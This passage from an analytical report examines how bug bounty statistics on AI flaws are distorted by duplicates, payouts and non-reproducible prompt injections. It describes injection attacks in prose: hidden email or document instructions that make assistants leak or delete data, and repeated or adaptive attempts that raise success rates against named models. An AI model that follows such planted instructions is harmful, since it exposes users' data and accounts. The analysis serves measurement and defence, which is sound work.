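The curl project is also tiny compared with the platform. If the 84,900 valid reports in the 2025 edition were a quarter of all submissions, the total was about 340,000. For curl, the drop from 15% to 5% meant about 18 fewer confirmed reports out of 180. Losing 18 valid reports would lower the platform's rate by about 0.005 percentage points.

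The problem also varied between projects. HackerOne compared curl for Stenberg with other open-source projects that pay bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report volume stayed mostly flat or declined slightly over the four quarters in which curl's rose sharply. Stenberg doesn't know why curl was hit harder.

A platform-wide acceptance rate can also differ greatly from the rate at most of the platform's programs. Suppose a platform has two large programs that each receive 5,000 submissions and accept 30%, and eight small ones that each receive 250 and accept 5%. The platform accepts 3,100 of 12,000 submissions, or 26%, although eight of its ten programs accept only 5%. The small programs' maintainers could rightly complain of a flood of bad reports even though the platform is correct that about a quarter of all submissions are valid.

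Programs that close can make this worse. If the eight small programs close, the platform's rate rises to 30% even though the reports have not improved.

The rates also count different things. For curl, "confirmed" means that a report led to a published vulnerability. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says the security company has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions since late 2017, or 19%. This rate would leave out any valid report that earned nothing. Rates of 15%, 19% and 25% could therefore describe submissions of the same quality.

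### One flaw or many?

Duplicates cause two problems in counts of AI flaws. Many researchers can report the same flaw in one product, and a weakness in one model can lead to reports about every product built on that model.

AI tools seem to be making both more common. Stenberg now gets very detailed duplicates that he thinks humans couldn't have written. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that researchers find one way around an authorization check and use AI to apply it across a customer's many web addresses. If the same missing check affects 30 addresses, a program could count 30 flaws or one. According to Paganini, Google has said that AI also makes it much easier to find variants of known problems.

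Suppose eight companies have each built an email assistant on the same model. All eight assistants follow instructions that an attacker hides in an email, and four also follow instructions hidden in shared documents. Researchers submit 40 reports, using 25 differently worded prompts, and every attack works.

| What counts as one flaw | Count |
|---|---|
| Each report of a working attack, including duplicates | 40 |
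| Each differently worded prompt | 25 |
| Each combination of a product and a route into it | 12 |
| Each affected product | 8 |
| Each weakness in a model | 1 |

All five counts describe the same findings. If a platform counted by product and route one year and by prompt the next, it would report a rise from 12 to 25, or 108%, with no new findings.

HackerOne's rule of merging reports that a single fix would resolve doesn't settle the count, because the number of fixes depends on who makes them. There are eight if each company stops its own assistant from sending data to unknown addresses, but there might be only one if the model's developer trains the model to ignore this kind of hidden text. Either way, each company compares a new report with what it already knows about its own product, so it would have no reason to mark the report as a duplicate of one sent to a competitor. A platform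 that adds up its customers' totals would therefore normally get at least eight.

The right way to count duplicates depends on the question. Prevalence depends on the number of affected products. If there are 20 such assistants on the market and the other 12 are safe, prevalence is 8 / 20 = 40%. Counting prompts instead would give 125%, which is impossible. For the number of separate mistakes developers made, a count of one may be closer to the truth, because eight companies inherited the same weakness. Those eight are therefore not independent evidence that developers in general are careless.

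Payment rules can also reduce several reports of the same flaw to a single payment. The Internet Bug Bounty's 2021 policy didn't cover cases where several people reported the same flaw. By September 2023, it limited payment to the first reporter the maintainers recognized. If the program had sometimes paid several people for the same flaw before then, the number of payments would have fallen even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

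### Estimating unreported flaws from duplicates

Duplicates, which programs usually treat as waste, can help estimate how many flaws nobody has reported yet. If most new reports describe flaws the program already knows about, researchers have probably found most of what they can find, but if nearly every report describes something new, there are probably many more to come.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they happened to see. One of their methods, the Chao1 estimator, needs only the number of distinct species seen, the number seen exactly once ($f_1$) and the number seen exactly twice ($f_2$). For flaws, it is

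$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{reported}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the estimated total, including flaws that nobody has reported.

Suppose researchers have reported 60 distinct flaws in a product. They reported 40 once, 12 twice and the other 8 more than twice. The estimate is 60 + 40² / (2 × 12), or about 127 flaws in all, so more than half would still be unreported.

The formula comes from a simple model in which researchers report every flaw independently and at the same average rate, $\lambda$ reports per flaw. If there are $S$ flaws, the Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) gives the expected number of flaws with zero, one and two reports:

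$$f_0 = S e^{-\lambda}, \qquad f_1 = S \lambda e^{-\lambda}, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} S \lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}$$

Squaring $f_1$ and dividing by $2 f_2$ gives $S e^{-\lambda}$, the number of unreported flaws. If some flaws are easier to find than others, this estimate is too low on average, so it is better understood as a minimum.

In the example, some flaws are clearly easier to find than others. If all flaws were reported at the same rate, $\lambda$ would be 2 × 12 / 40 = 0.6, and only about 3 flaws would have received three or more reports, but 8 did. The true total is therefore probably above 127, if the other assumptions hold. The estimate is also imprecise because it depends heavily on the 12 flaws with two reports. The usual 95% interval runs from about 89 to 213.

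The count of distinct flaws can't replace this calculation. Here are three products with 60 reported flaws each:

| Reported once | Reported twice | Reported more often | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 62 |
| 40 | 12 | 8 | 127 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 1,742 |

A press release that gave only the number of unique valid reports would make these three products look the same. (The last estimate is nearly worthless as a number, since it depends on a single flaw with two reports, but it does show that researchers are nowhere near running out of flaws to report.)

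### When the estimate breaks down

Shared AI tools undermine the assumption that researchers work independently. According to Sprague, nearly 90% of the researchers on HackerOne use frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. If two people point the same model at the same product, they may find and miss the same flaws. Suppose this adds a second report to 20 of the 40 flaws that had only one. Then 20 flaws have one report and 32 have two, and the estimate falls from 127 to 66 (60 + 20² / 64). Researchers now seem to have found almost all the flaws, even though the product has as many as before.

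Uneven payouts cause a different error, because researchers hardly look for flaws that earn little. If a product had 100 flaws that pay well, with an average of two reports each, and 400 that pay badly, with an average of 0.05, researchers would on average report about 106 distinct flaws, 46 of them once and 28 twice. The formula would then give a total of about 145, although there are 500. That figure is correct as a minimum, but anyone who took it as the likely total would miss most of the flaws. If a program's scope excludes jailbreaks, the estimate can't include them.

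Other problems push the estimate up. The formula assumes that flaws stay in place while researchers look for them. If a company fixes each one soon after the first report, a second report never arrives, and flaws that were easy to find look hard to find. Researchers may also not report a flaw if they suspect someone else already has, since a duplicate usually earns nothing.

The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg predicted a higher risk of duplicates when it reopened, presumably because several people could find the same flaw during the break. At the earlier pace of more than one report a day, about 30 could have piled up. But his weekly note of August 8 mentions only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, the same numbers he had recorded for a week in April. Most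 of the reports that people would have sent in July apparently never came, or came much later, so the number of reports also depends on whether a program is open when people feel like looking for flaws.

The rules for merging reports may matter most. If triage treats the two reports of each of the 12 twice-reported flaws as different flaws because the prompts are worded differently, the count becomes 72 distinct flaws, of which 64 have one report and none have two. The original formula would then divide by zero, and the version ecologists use in such cases gives 72 + (64 × 63) / 2, or about 2,100, compared with 127 when those reports are merged.

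For these reasons, applying the formula to a whole platform's AI reports would produce a meaningless number, even if the platform published how often researchers reported each flaw. It could be useful within a single program that applies one rule for merging reports and records every duplicate. A live hacking event such as Google's in Tokyo fits the formula's assumptions better than a standing program does, because many people attack the same products over a short time and the company can delay fixes until the end. The organizers would still have to ask participants whom they worked with and which AI tools they used.

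## Accounting for payouts and researcher attention

Payouts influence what researchers look for, long before any report reaches triage. If a program pays more for one kind of flaw, researchers will probably spend more hours on it and report it more often, even if developers introduce it no more often than before. So the mix of reports depends on payouts as well as on the mix of flaws. In the formula for the expected count, payouts mostly affect $p_{\text{look}}$, but they also affect $p_{\text{report}}$, because writing up a flaw takes time.

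For someone who wants to earn money, the time a search takes and its chance of success matter as well as the posted reward. Suppose a researcher would need to spend 100 hours looking for a way to make an AI assistant leak email, with a one-in-five chance of earning $15,000. The expected earnings are $30 an hour. A simpler flaw that takes 5 hours and has an even chance of earning $500 comes to $50 an hour, so it may attract more work despite the smaller reward.

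Google bases rewards in its AI program on what an attack achieves and how important the product is. Flagship products include Gemini and the AI features in Search and Gmail, while standard products include AI Studio. The amounts below come from SecurityWeek, except the last row, which comes from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

| What the attack achieves | Product | Top reward before bonuses |
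|---|---|---|
| Changes a victim's account or data | Flagship | $20,000 |
| Changes a victim's account or data | Standard | $15,000 |
| Leaks sensitive data | Flagship or standard | $15,000 |
| Leaks sensitive data | Other | $10,000 |
| Enables phishing, or steals a model | Any | $5,000 |

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google hoped the reward table would help researchers focus on the "highest-impact (and highest-reward-value!) targets". The table may also affect how researchers describe what they find. If hidden text in a document can make Gemini either leak a victim's files or delete them, a researcher can earn up to $5,000 more by demonstrating the deletion. A count of reports by outcome might then show one attack that changes data and no leaks, even though the same flaw allows both.

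### HackerOne's study of 68 bounty cuts

In the 2025 edition of its report, HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%. It compared the number of valid reports in the 12 weeks before and after each cut. Valid reports fell in 73% of programs, and the average change was a 22% drop.

HackerOne makes two different claims about critical vulnerabilities. In the main text, it says they "dropped by half". In a caption on the same page, it says 50% of programs saw a decline in critical submissions, and Williams repeats only the caption's claim. Suppose ten programs each received four critical reports before a cut. If five then received three, 50% of programs saw a decline, but the total fell only from 40 to 35, or 12.5%. If all ten received two, the total halved and 100% of programs saw a decline.

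The caption's version would be weak evidence that cuts matter. Critical reports are rare, so many programs will receive fewer in any given 12 weeks just by chance. If a program averages two per period and a cut has no effect, it will receive fewer afterwards about 40% of the time, more about 40%, and the same number about 20%. Among 68 such programs, about 27 would have a decline, give or take 4, compared with 34 under HackerOne's 50% figure.

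Chance probably doesn't explain the 73% (about 50 of 68 programs). But something other than the cuts could have caused part of the decline, and HackerOne doesn't describe a control group of programs that kept their rewards the same.

One possibility is that programs cut rewards after an unusual surge. Suppose a program normally gets 39 valid reports in 12 weeks, then gets 50, overspends its budget and cuts its bounties. If it gets 39 again in the next 12 weeks, it will show a 22% drop even if no researcher cared about the cut. Programs do change their terms because of surges. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities in its open-source program after a sharp rise in automated submissions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. (Google said many of these were invalid, so they would have affected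 a count of valid reports less.)

Programs also tend to receive fewer reports as they age, because researchers find the easy flaws early. Sridhar and Ng (2021) measured this with HackerOne data in *Hacking for good*. When they compared each program with itself over time, monthly valid reports fell by 0.128 for every month of age. Over 12 weeks, that is about 0.35 fewer reports a month, or 9% for the median program, which received four a month. Their estimate without that comparison implies a fall of only 1.5%. Aging might therefore explain a large part of HackerOne's 22% drop or almost none of it.

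As with scope updates, HackerOne could isolate the effect of cutting rewards by comparing programs that cut them with similar programs that had a similar surge but kept their rewards. Cutting rewards seems very likely to have some effect, but the study doesn't show how large it is.

### Academic estimates of the response to price

Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in rewards. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 10% higher reward brings 2% more reports.

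Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program, using over 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020. They concluded that researchers work mostly for reasons other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism. They also thought the true elasticity was probably higher, because they had no measure of the flaws' severity.

Their estimate applies to small programs. In their main model, a given percentage increase in bounties adds the same number of reports to programs of every size. The coefficient on the logarithm of the bounty is 0.79, so the elasticity is 0.79 / 4 = 0.20 for a program with four valid reports a month, but only 0.04 for one with 20. This difference follows from how they built the model and isn't evidence that researchers care less about money at large programs.

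*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of vulnerabilities reported to Google's main program in the 18 months before it raised rewards in July 2024 with the number in the six months after. The top reward for Tier 0, the most important targets, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for Tier 3 stayed the same. The counts exclude duplicates and findings from grants or live events.

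| | Bugs per month | Average reward paid | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4, then 48.3 (+37%) | $1,507, then $4,175 (+177%) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33, then 3.33 (+900%) | $7,417, then $16,626 (+124%) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the Tier 0 elasticity is 35 times as high. The Tier 0 estimate has a wide interval because it comes from few bugs (6 before the increase and 20 after), but even the low end is well above the estimate for all bugs.

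The increase also seems to have drawn attention away from other flaws. Tier 2's share of all bugs fell by 52%, from about 29% to 14%. Because the total rose, the number of Tier 2 bugs fell less, from roughly 10 a month to 7. That drop doesn't show that Google made its Tier 2 products about a third safer, because researchers had probably just moved to better-paid targets.

The evidence that higher rewards increased the total number of bugs is weaker. Bugs also rose 11% in two Google programs that hadn't changed their rewards, although that could easily be chance. When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own program in October 2024, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value bugs remained. Leaving out the cloud bugs could hide a real effect, because a large grant at the end of 2024 may have drawn top researchers away from regular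 work in the main program.

### Why the estimates differ

HackerOne didn't publish the average size of the cuts, so its study doesn't give an elasticity directly. The accompanying charts show medians of −35% and −54%, but HackerOne doesn't say whether these are changes in bounties or in reports. The table shows the elasticity if the average cut was 20% (the minimum), 35% or 54%.

| Assumed average cut | Elasticity implied by a 22% fall | Fall expected at an elasticity of 0.2 |
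|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 4% |
| 35% | 0.63 | 7% |
| 54% | 0.41 | 11% |

All three implied elasticities are at least twice the academic estimates for all bugs. Surges and aging would exaggerate HackerOne's result, while other problems could make the academic estimates too low.

One of these problems is measuring the price. Both academic studies used the average reward that programs paid, which depends on what researchers found as well as on the posted rates. In the Google programs with unchanged rewards, the average payment still rose by 76%. Sridhar and Ng also made no statistical correction for programs that raise their bounties because they are receiving fewer reports. If many programs do this, high bounties will coincide with low report counts, and researchers will seem less interested in money than they are.

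Researchers also differ in what they want. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who earn much of their income from bounties, from incidental researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product. An incidental researcher needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying more than that changes little. This fits their finding that the higher rewards didn't attract more newcomers overall, but did attract a few very productive ones. HackerOne's program managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care little about bounty size and the best hackers care more.

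Reputation can make even professionals look insensitive to bounties. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, use a model in which a researcher's gain from a valid report is the bounty $p$ plus a reputational benefit $r$. If researchers respond to the total with elasticity $\eta_{\text{total}}$, their elasticity with respect to the bounty alone is

$$\eta_{\text{bounty}} = \eta_{\text{total}} \cdot \frac{p}{p + r}$$

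For example, if a report brings $1,000 in cash and reputation worth $3,000, halving the bounty lowers the total by only 12.5%. A researcher whose effort is proportional to the total would have a bounty elasticity of 0.25. Cuts can still do harm. Oyama and colleagues note that curl's maintainer acknowledged, months before the project stopped paying, that lower rewards would deter some highly skilled researchers.

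A payout cut may also have a bigger effect than an increase of the same size, because a researcher on HackerOne can easily switch to another program that pays more. If a program loses 22 reports after a cut and 15 of them go to other HackerOne programs, HackerOne's total falls by only 7. The elasticity for a single program can therefore be much higher than for a platform's total.

### Two equally common flaws at different prices

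Suppose AI products contain 1,000 flaws that let an attacker change a victim's data and 1,000 that enable phishing, and that both kinds are equally hard to find. If the rewards were equal, researchers would report 50 of each. But the reward is $20,000 for a data flaw and $5,000 for a phishing flaw, as in Google's table. If the elasticity $\eta$ is the same at every price, quadrupling the reward multiplies the number of reports by $4^{\eta}$.

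| Response to price | Data flaws reported | Phishing flaws reported | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\eta$ = 0) | 50 | 50 | 50% and 50% |
| Low ($\eta$ = 0.2) | 66 | 50 | 57% and 43% |
| High ($\eta$ = 1) | 200 | 50 | 80% and 20% |

The low value is close to the academic estimates for all bugs, and the high value is close to what HackerOne's study implies if the average cut was near 20%. The distortion is often small enough to ignore at the low value, but at the high value, data flaws look four times as common as phishing flaws when the two are equally common.

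Working backwards from reports to flaws is harder because an outsider doesn't know how strongly researchers respond to payouts (the elasticity). If 80% of reports concern data flaws and the rest concern phishing flaws, data flaws could be four times as common as phishing flaws (with no response to payouts), three times as common (with a weak response) or equally common (with a strong response).

The table leaves phishing reports at 50, which assumes that researchers work extra hours on the data flaws. If they take those hours from phishing instead and the total stays at 100 reports, a high response gives 80 data reports and 20 phishing reports. Phishing reports would then fall by 60% even though no one had fixed any flaws.

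The Tier 0 elasticity of 7.24 doesn't work in this calculation, because it would multiply reports of data flaws by nearly 23,000, producing far more reports than there are flaws. An estimate from a few bugs and one price increase can show that researchers responded strongly, but it can't predict what they would do at a very different price.

### Do high rewards pick out the most serious flaws?

This selection may be useful. Programs pay more for flaws that could do more harm, so a count that favors well-paid flaws may be a better guide to risk than a neutral one. In the example, if each data flaw does four times as much harm as each phishing flaw, data flaws account for 80% of the total harm, which is also their share of reports in the high-response case. The two shares match whenever rewards are proportional to harm and reports are proportional to rewards.

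A security team deciding where to spend its time could then use the mix of reports as a rough ranking of risks, even though the mix would be a very poor measure of how common each type of flaw is. If researchers respond weakly to higher payouts, data flaws make up only 57% of reports, and the mix understates their importance.

Reward amounts are only loosely related to harm. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google cut its Chrome payouts in May 2026, then quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption flaws to $2,000 in October, although the harm such flaws can do presumably hadn't quadrupled. Google also applied the new rates to unevaluated reports received since April 30. The average payout for those reports may rise, but the new rates can't have influenced the people who had already sent them.

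Bounties also vary by industry. In HackerOne's 2025 edition, the median bounty for a critical flaw was $60,000 in cryptocurrency programs and $3,000 in telecommunications. The difference probably has more to do with how easily a thief could turn the flaw into money and how much the companies can afford to pay than with how many people the flaw could affect. A flaw in a phone network could affect far more people than one in a small cryptocurrency exchange.

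Business logic flaws, which let someone misuse a process such as refunds, are another exception. HackerOne considers them high-risk, but total payouts for them fell 5% in the 2025 edition even though valid reports rose 19%. The average reward per report therefore fell by about 20% (0.95 / 1.19 = 0.80).

Better tools may be part of the explanation. In her interview with Zorz, HackerOne's chief executive said that 68% of surveyed researchers felt AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties, and that 72% named business logic as their fastest-growing category. If AI halves the time needed to find a flaw, a researcher can earn more per hour even if the bounty falls by 20%.

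A ranking based on rewards also leaves out whatever programs refuse to pay for, including the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### Researchers' shift toward AI

Researchers' attention has moved toward AI quickly. In HackerOne's surveys, the share of researchers who test AI products rose from 9% to 19% in a year, though 96% in the second survey tested web applications. That survey had 1,825 respondents, all of whom had submitted at least one valid report since June 2024.

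If the number of active researchers stayed the same, about 2.1 times as many people were testing AI (19 / 9). Valid AI reports rose by a factor of 3.10, so reports per AI tester rose by about 47%. Prompt injection reports per AI tester roughly tripled (6.40 / 2.11 = 3.03). The additional testers could account for much of the growth in AI reports, but less of the growth in prompt injection reports. The rest could come from more hours per person, better techniques, easier targets or changes in labeling.

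This calculation treats every tester alike, although 31% of respondents spent one to nine hours a week on hacking and 29% spent 30 or more. If the researchers who moved to AI were full-time, the hours spent on it could have grown much more than the number of people. HackerOne also reports that 41% of respondents were already testing AI assets as part of their work, more than twice the 19%. HackerOne doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how it worded the questions. Comparing the 41% with the previous year's 9% would wrongly suggest that the number of testers had more than quadrupled.

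Among researchers asked about their AI security skills, 82% were developing skills in prompt injection, but only 21% were developing skills specific to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Researchers would therefore probably report more prompt injection flaws than MCP flaws even if both were equally common.

HackerOne presents the 82% as a share of surveyed researchers, but it calculated each percentage from the people who answered that question. It also reports that 58% of respondents had developed skills in AI security. If only those respondents answered the question behind the 82%, that figure would represent about 48% of the whole sample. The survey took place in July and August 2025, just after the year covered by the 540% increase, so some of these skills may not have led to reports until the following year.

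Higher pay per report probably explains little of this shift. Although total rewards for AI reports rose 339%, the average reward rose by only about 42%. At an elasticity of 0.2, that increase would lead to about 8% more reports. The elasticity would have to be 5 to explain the whole 210% increase in reports, which is within the range Wang and colleagues found for Tier 0 but far above their estimate for all bugs.

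New programs may have mattered more. When a company starts paying for AI flaws that previously earned nothing, the percentage increase in the reward is infinite, so these elasticities can't predict how many more reports it will get.

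## Accounting for findings that do not reproduce every time

An attack on a language model can work once and fail on the next attempt, so a triager may accept or reject the same report by chance. The chance of acceptance depends on the attack's success rate (the share of attempts in which it works), how many attempts the triager makes, and how many of those must succeed. All three affect $p_{\text{reproduce}}$ in the formula for the expected count.

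*Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024) describes an injection that should have made an application answer "Secure" every time. The application answered "Insecure" on the first attempt, but the injection worked when Selvi repeated exactly the same input. A triager who stopped after one attempt would have concluded that the application was safe.

### Why the same attack works only sometimes

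A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that in an agent, one different token can lead to a different search or tool call, which changes the steps that follow. Suppose an attack works only if an email assistant opens the attacker's message, follows the hidden instruction, finds the data and sends it out. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

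Developers can make a model's output less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with showing that this is the main cause of variation at temperature zero. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these numerical differences are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. They should therefore matter most for attacks the model is about equally likely to follow or ignore.

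Other differences between the researcher's test and the triager's are systematic. The model's context may include an earlier conversation, a saved memory or a retrieved document that the triager's account doesn't have. The accounts may also have different tools switched on, or a web page may have changed between tests. If an injection works only when the assistant can send email without asking, a triager whose account requires confirmation will get zero successes whether they try 10 times or 1,000.

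The vendor may also change the model or a filter before the report is triaged. Suppose this happens every four weeks, and each update stops half of the reported attacks. If triage takes one week, a quarter of reports will be triaged after an update, and 12.5% of all reported attacks will no longer work. If a backlog stretches triage to three weeks, that rises to 37.5%. Slower triage alone would reduce reproducible reports from 87.5 to 62.5 out of every 100, a 29% drop.

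HackerOne advises customers to freeze non-critical updates to an AI system during a bounty and to announce emergency patches with a timestamp and version. The freeze would help most in a short event, because a company that keeps a bounty open all year can't stop updating its product.

### Which programs set a threshold

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty sets an explicit reproducibility threshold of 50% for agent hijacks. The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts OpenAI makes or whether each one starts in a new conversation. OpenAI's test for biological-risk jailbreaks has ten questions. If a prompt works on each question 90% of the time, independently, it would succeed on all ten in a single run only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

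Microsoft requires reproduction but gives no minimum rate. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, so an attack that an update has already stopped doesn't qualify. For attacks that infer private information from a model's answers, Microsoft requires "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy" but doesn't specify a number.

Microsoft has also used reliability to grade reports. *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* describes three levels of quality, and the upper two require a demonstration that works reliably "within a reasonable period of time". A report with an unreliable demonstration could still count as low quality. Microsoft has replaced these levels with "complete" and "not complete" for reports submitted since October 20, 2026. A critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection now earns $8,000 if the report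 is complete and $800 if it isn't. If completeness still depends on a reliable demonstration, an injection that works 30% of the time could stay in Microsoft's count but earn only the smaller reward, whereas OpenAI's rule would exclude it.

According to HackerOne's *Beyond the Noise*, the company's triage service checks every submission it receives for reproducibility, and more than 85% of programs use the service. HackerOne doesn't specify there or in its guide to AI bounties how often an attack must work to count as reproducible. Bugcrowd requires researchers to verify by hand that findings made with generative AI are reproducible, but this rule covers AI-assisted reports and doesn't set a success rate for attacks on AI products. Google and Anthropic don't appear to have published a minimum success rate for their bounty programs either.

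tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a blog post on designing such programs, claims that many bounty programs require a flaw to reproduce at least half the time, but names none. Without published rules, two triagers on the same platform could easily treat the same erratic attack differently.

### What ten attempts can show

If every attempt has the same chance of success $s$, independently of the others, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of at least $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

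$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} s^i (1-s)^{n-i}$$

The table applies this to 10 attempts under a lenient rule and a strict one.

| True success rate | Accepted if 1 of 10 must work | Accepted if 5 of 10 must work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 97% | 15% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If a program receives 100 reports at each of these four rates, it accepts about 362 under the lenient rule and 173 under the strict one. Switching from the strict rule to the lenient one would therefore more than double its count of valid reports, even with the same submissions and flaws.

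The strict rule resembles OpenAI's, but it rejects 38% of attacks that work exactly half the time. More attempts reduce errors for attacks above or below the threshold, but an attack right at it will always have a roughly even chance of being rejected. With 10 attempts, triage accepts 37% of attacks whose true success rate is 40% and rejects 17% of those whose true rate is 60%. With 100 attempts and a requirement of 50 successes, both errors drop to 2% or 3%.

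A threshold also exaggerates improvement. Suppose a developer reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%. The attack now harms half as many victims, but the chance that triage accepts a report of it falls from 83% to 15%, so the number of valid reports would fall by 82%.

Attacks that many people report can pass the threshold anyway. If ten researchers separately report an attack that works 30% of the time, and triagers test each report separately, there is an 80% chance that at least one report passes. Whether an unreliable attack appears in the statistics can then depend on how many people report it.

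### Rejected attacks that still do harm

An attack with a 10% success rate almost never passes the strict rule. But if a criminal sends it to 1,000 people whose assistants each have a 10% chance of obeying, it will succeed 100 times on average. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes will usually be within about 10 of that.

The average would also be 10% if some setting made the attack always work on 100 of the 1,000 accounts and never on the other 900. A triage team that tried the attack 10 times on one account would then see it succeed every time or never, depending on that account's setting. A success rate measured on one test account therefore can't show how many customers are vulnerable.

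tianpan.co makes the case against strict thresholds with an agent that handles a million tool calls a day, where an injection with an 8% success rate would cause 80,000 unauthorized transfers. That figure is right only if every one of the million calls involves the attack. If one call in 10,000 does, there would be 8 transfers a day. This is still a serious problem for a bank, and a 50% rule would keep it out of the count.

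### Success rates over repeated attempts

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested attacks on models with public weights and found that repeated attempts were close to independent. Its best family of attacks worked about half the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success over 99% of the time, but an attacker who resent a single prompt ten times would succeed about 94% of the time, because the outcomes for any one prompt tend to cluster. The binomial distribution is a reasonable approximation for one prompt on one setup.

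The binomial prediction works much less well for an average across many scenarios, which is what AI developers usually publish. The table compares this prediction, calculated from the single-attempt rate, with results for several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site.

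| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

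The formula's predictions are all too high, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.5, all 100 attempts failed in 37% of cases, which would be almost impossible if each attempt had a 4.7% chance of succeeding. A model's average rate is therefore not enough to reliably estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve using the formula.

Opus 5 was clearly an improvement on Opus 4.8, since the rate within 15 attempts fell by 64%. But the 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and the 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the older one after Claude models had nearly saturated it. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

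The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose tenfold between the first attempt and the 15th. If the attempts repeated the same attack, this suggests that most of the remaining successes come from attacks that rarely work, because attacks that always work would have added nothing after the first attempt. A program with a 50% reproduction threshold would then reject nearly all of these successes.

An attack's success rate also depends heavily on the product around the model. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. In the graphical interface, the attack got through in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. A triager who tests a report in a vendor's coding tool could therefore reject an attack that works well in the same vendor's browser agent.

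Real attackers can also change their prompts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.5 looked safer. The adaptive attacks reversed that order, succeeding on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 5. Against the other five agents, the adaptive attacks succeeded on between 79% and 95% of tasks.

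Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks where the goal was to change the agent's answer, but on only 8% where it was to change something in an application. Bounty programs mostly pay for the second kind, so a high overall attack success rate in a benchmark doesn't imply a high rate of findings they would accept.

### Lucky transcripts and invented results

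Triage teams can also accept findings that reproduce less often than reported. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each version 10 times. There is a 96% chance that at least one version works five or more times. The researcher can honestly report that this version reproduced at least half the time, but it has only a 15% chance of doing so again in 10 new attempts. Triage teams should therefore count only their own attempts, or ask how many other versions the researcher tried.

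A program that accepts a single transcript as proof cannot distinguish an attack that rarely works from one that works every time. Someone who makes 200 attempts at an attack with a 1% success rate has an 87% chance of getting at least one authentic transcript in which it works.

In other cases, the reported effect never occurred. Selvi warns that a model may invent a list of its earlier instructions, or respond as if something the attacker suggested exists when it doesn't. Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude cases where the model only "pretends to run" a researcher's code. GitHub, which runs its own bounty for its Copilot coding assistant, rejects reports of strings suggested by Copilot that resemble access tokens. Such strings may not give access to anything.

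Repeating the attack doesn't catch made-up output, because a model can invent a convincing secret 10 times out of 10. It is better for the triager to put a random 12-digit number in a test mailbox and see whether the attack returns it, since the chance of guessing that number is one in a trillion. For attacks that take an action, the triager can check whether the attack sent the email or deleted the file.

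### Confirming a fix

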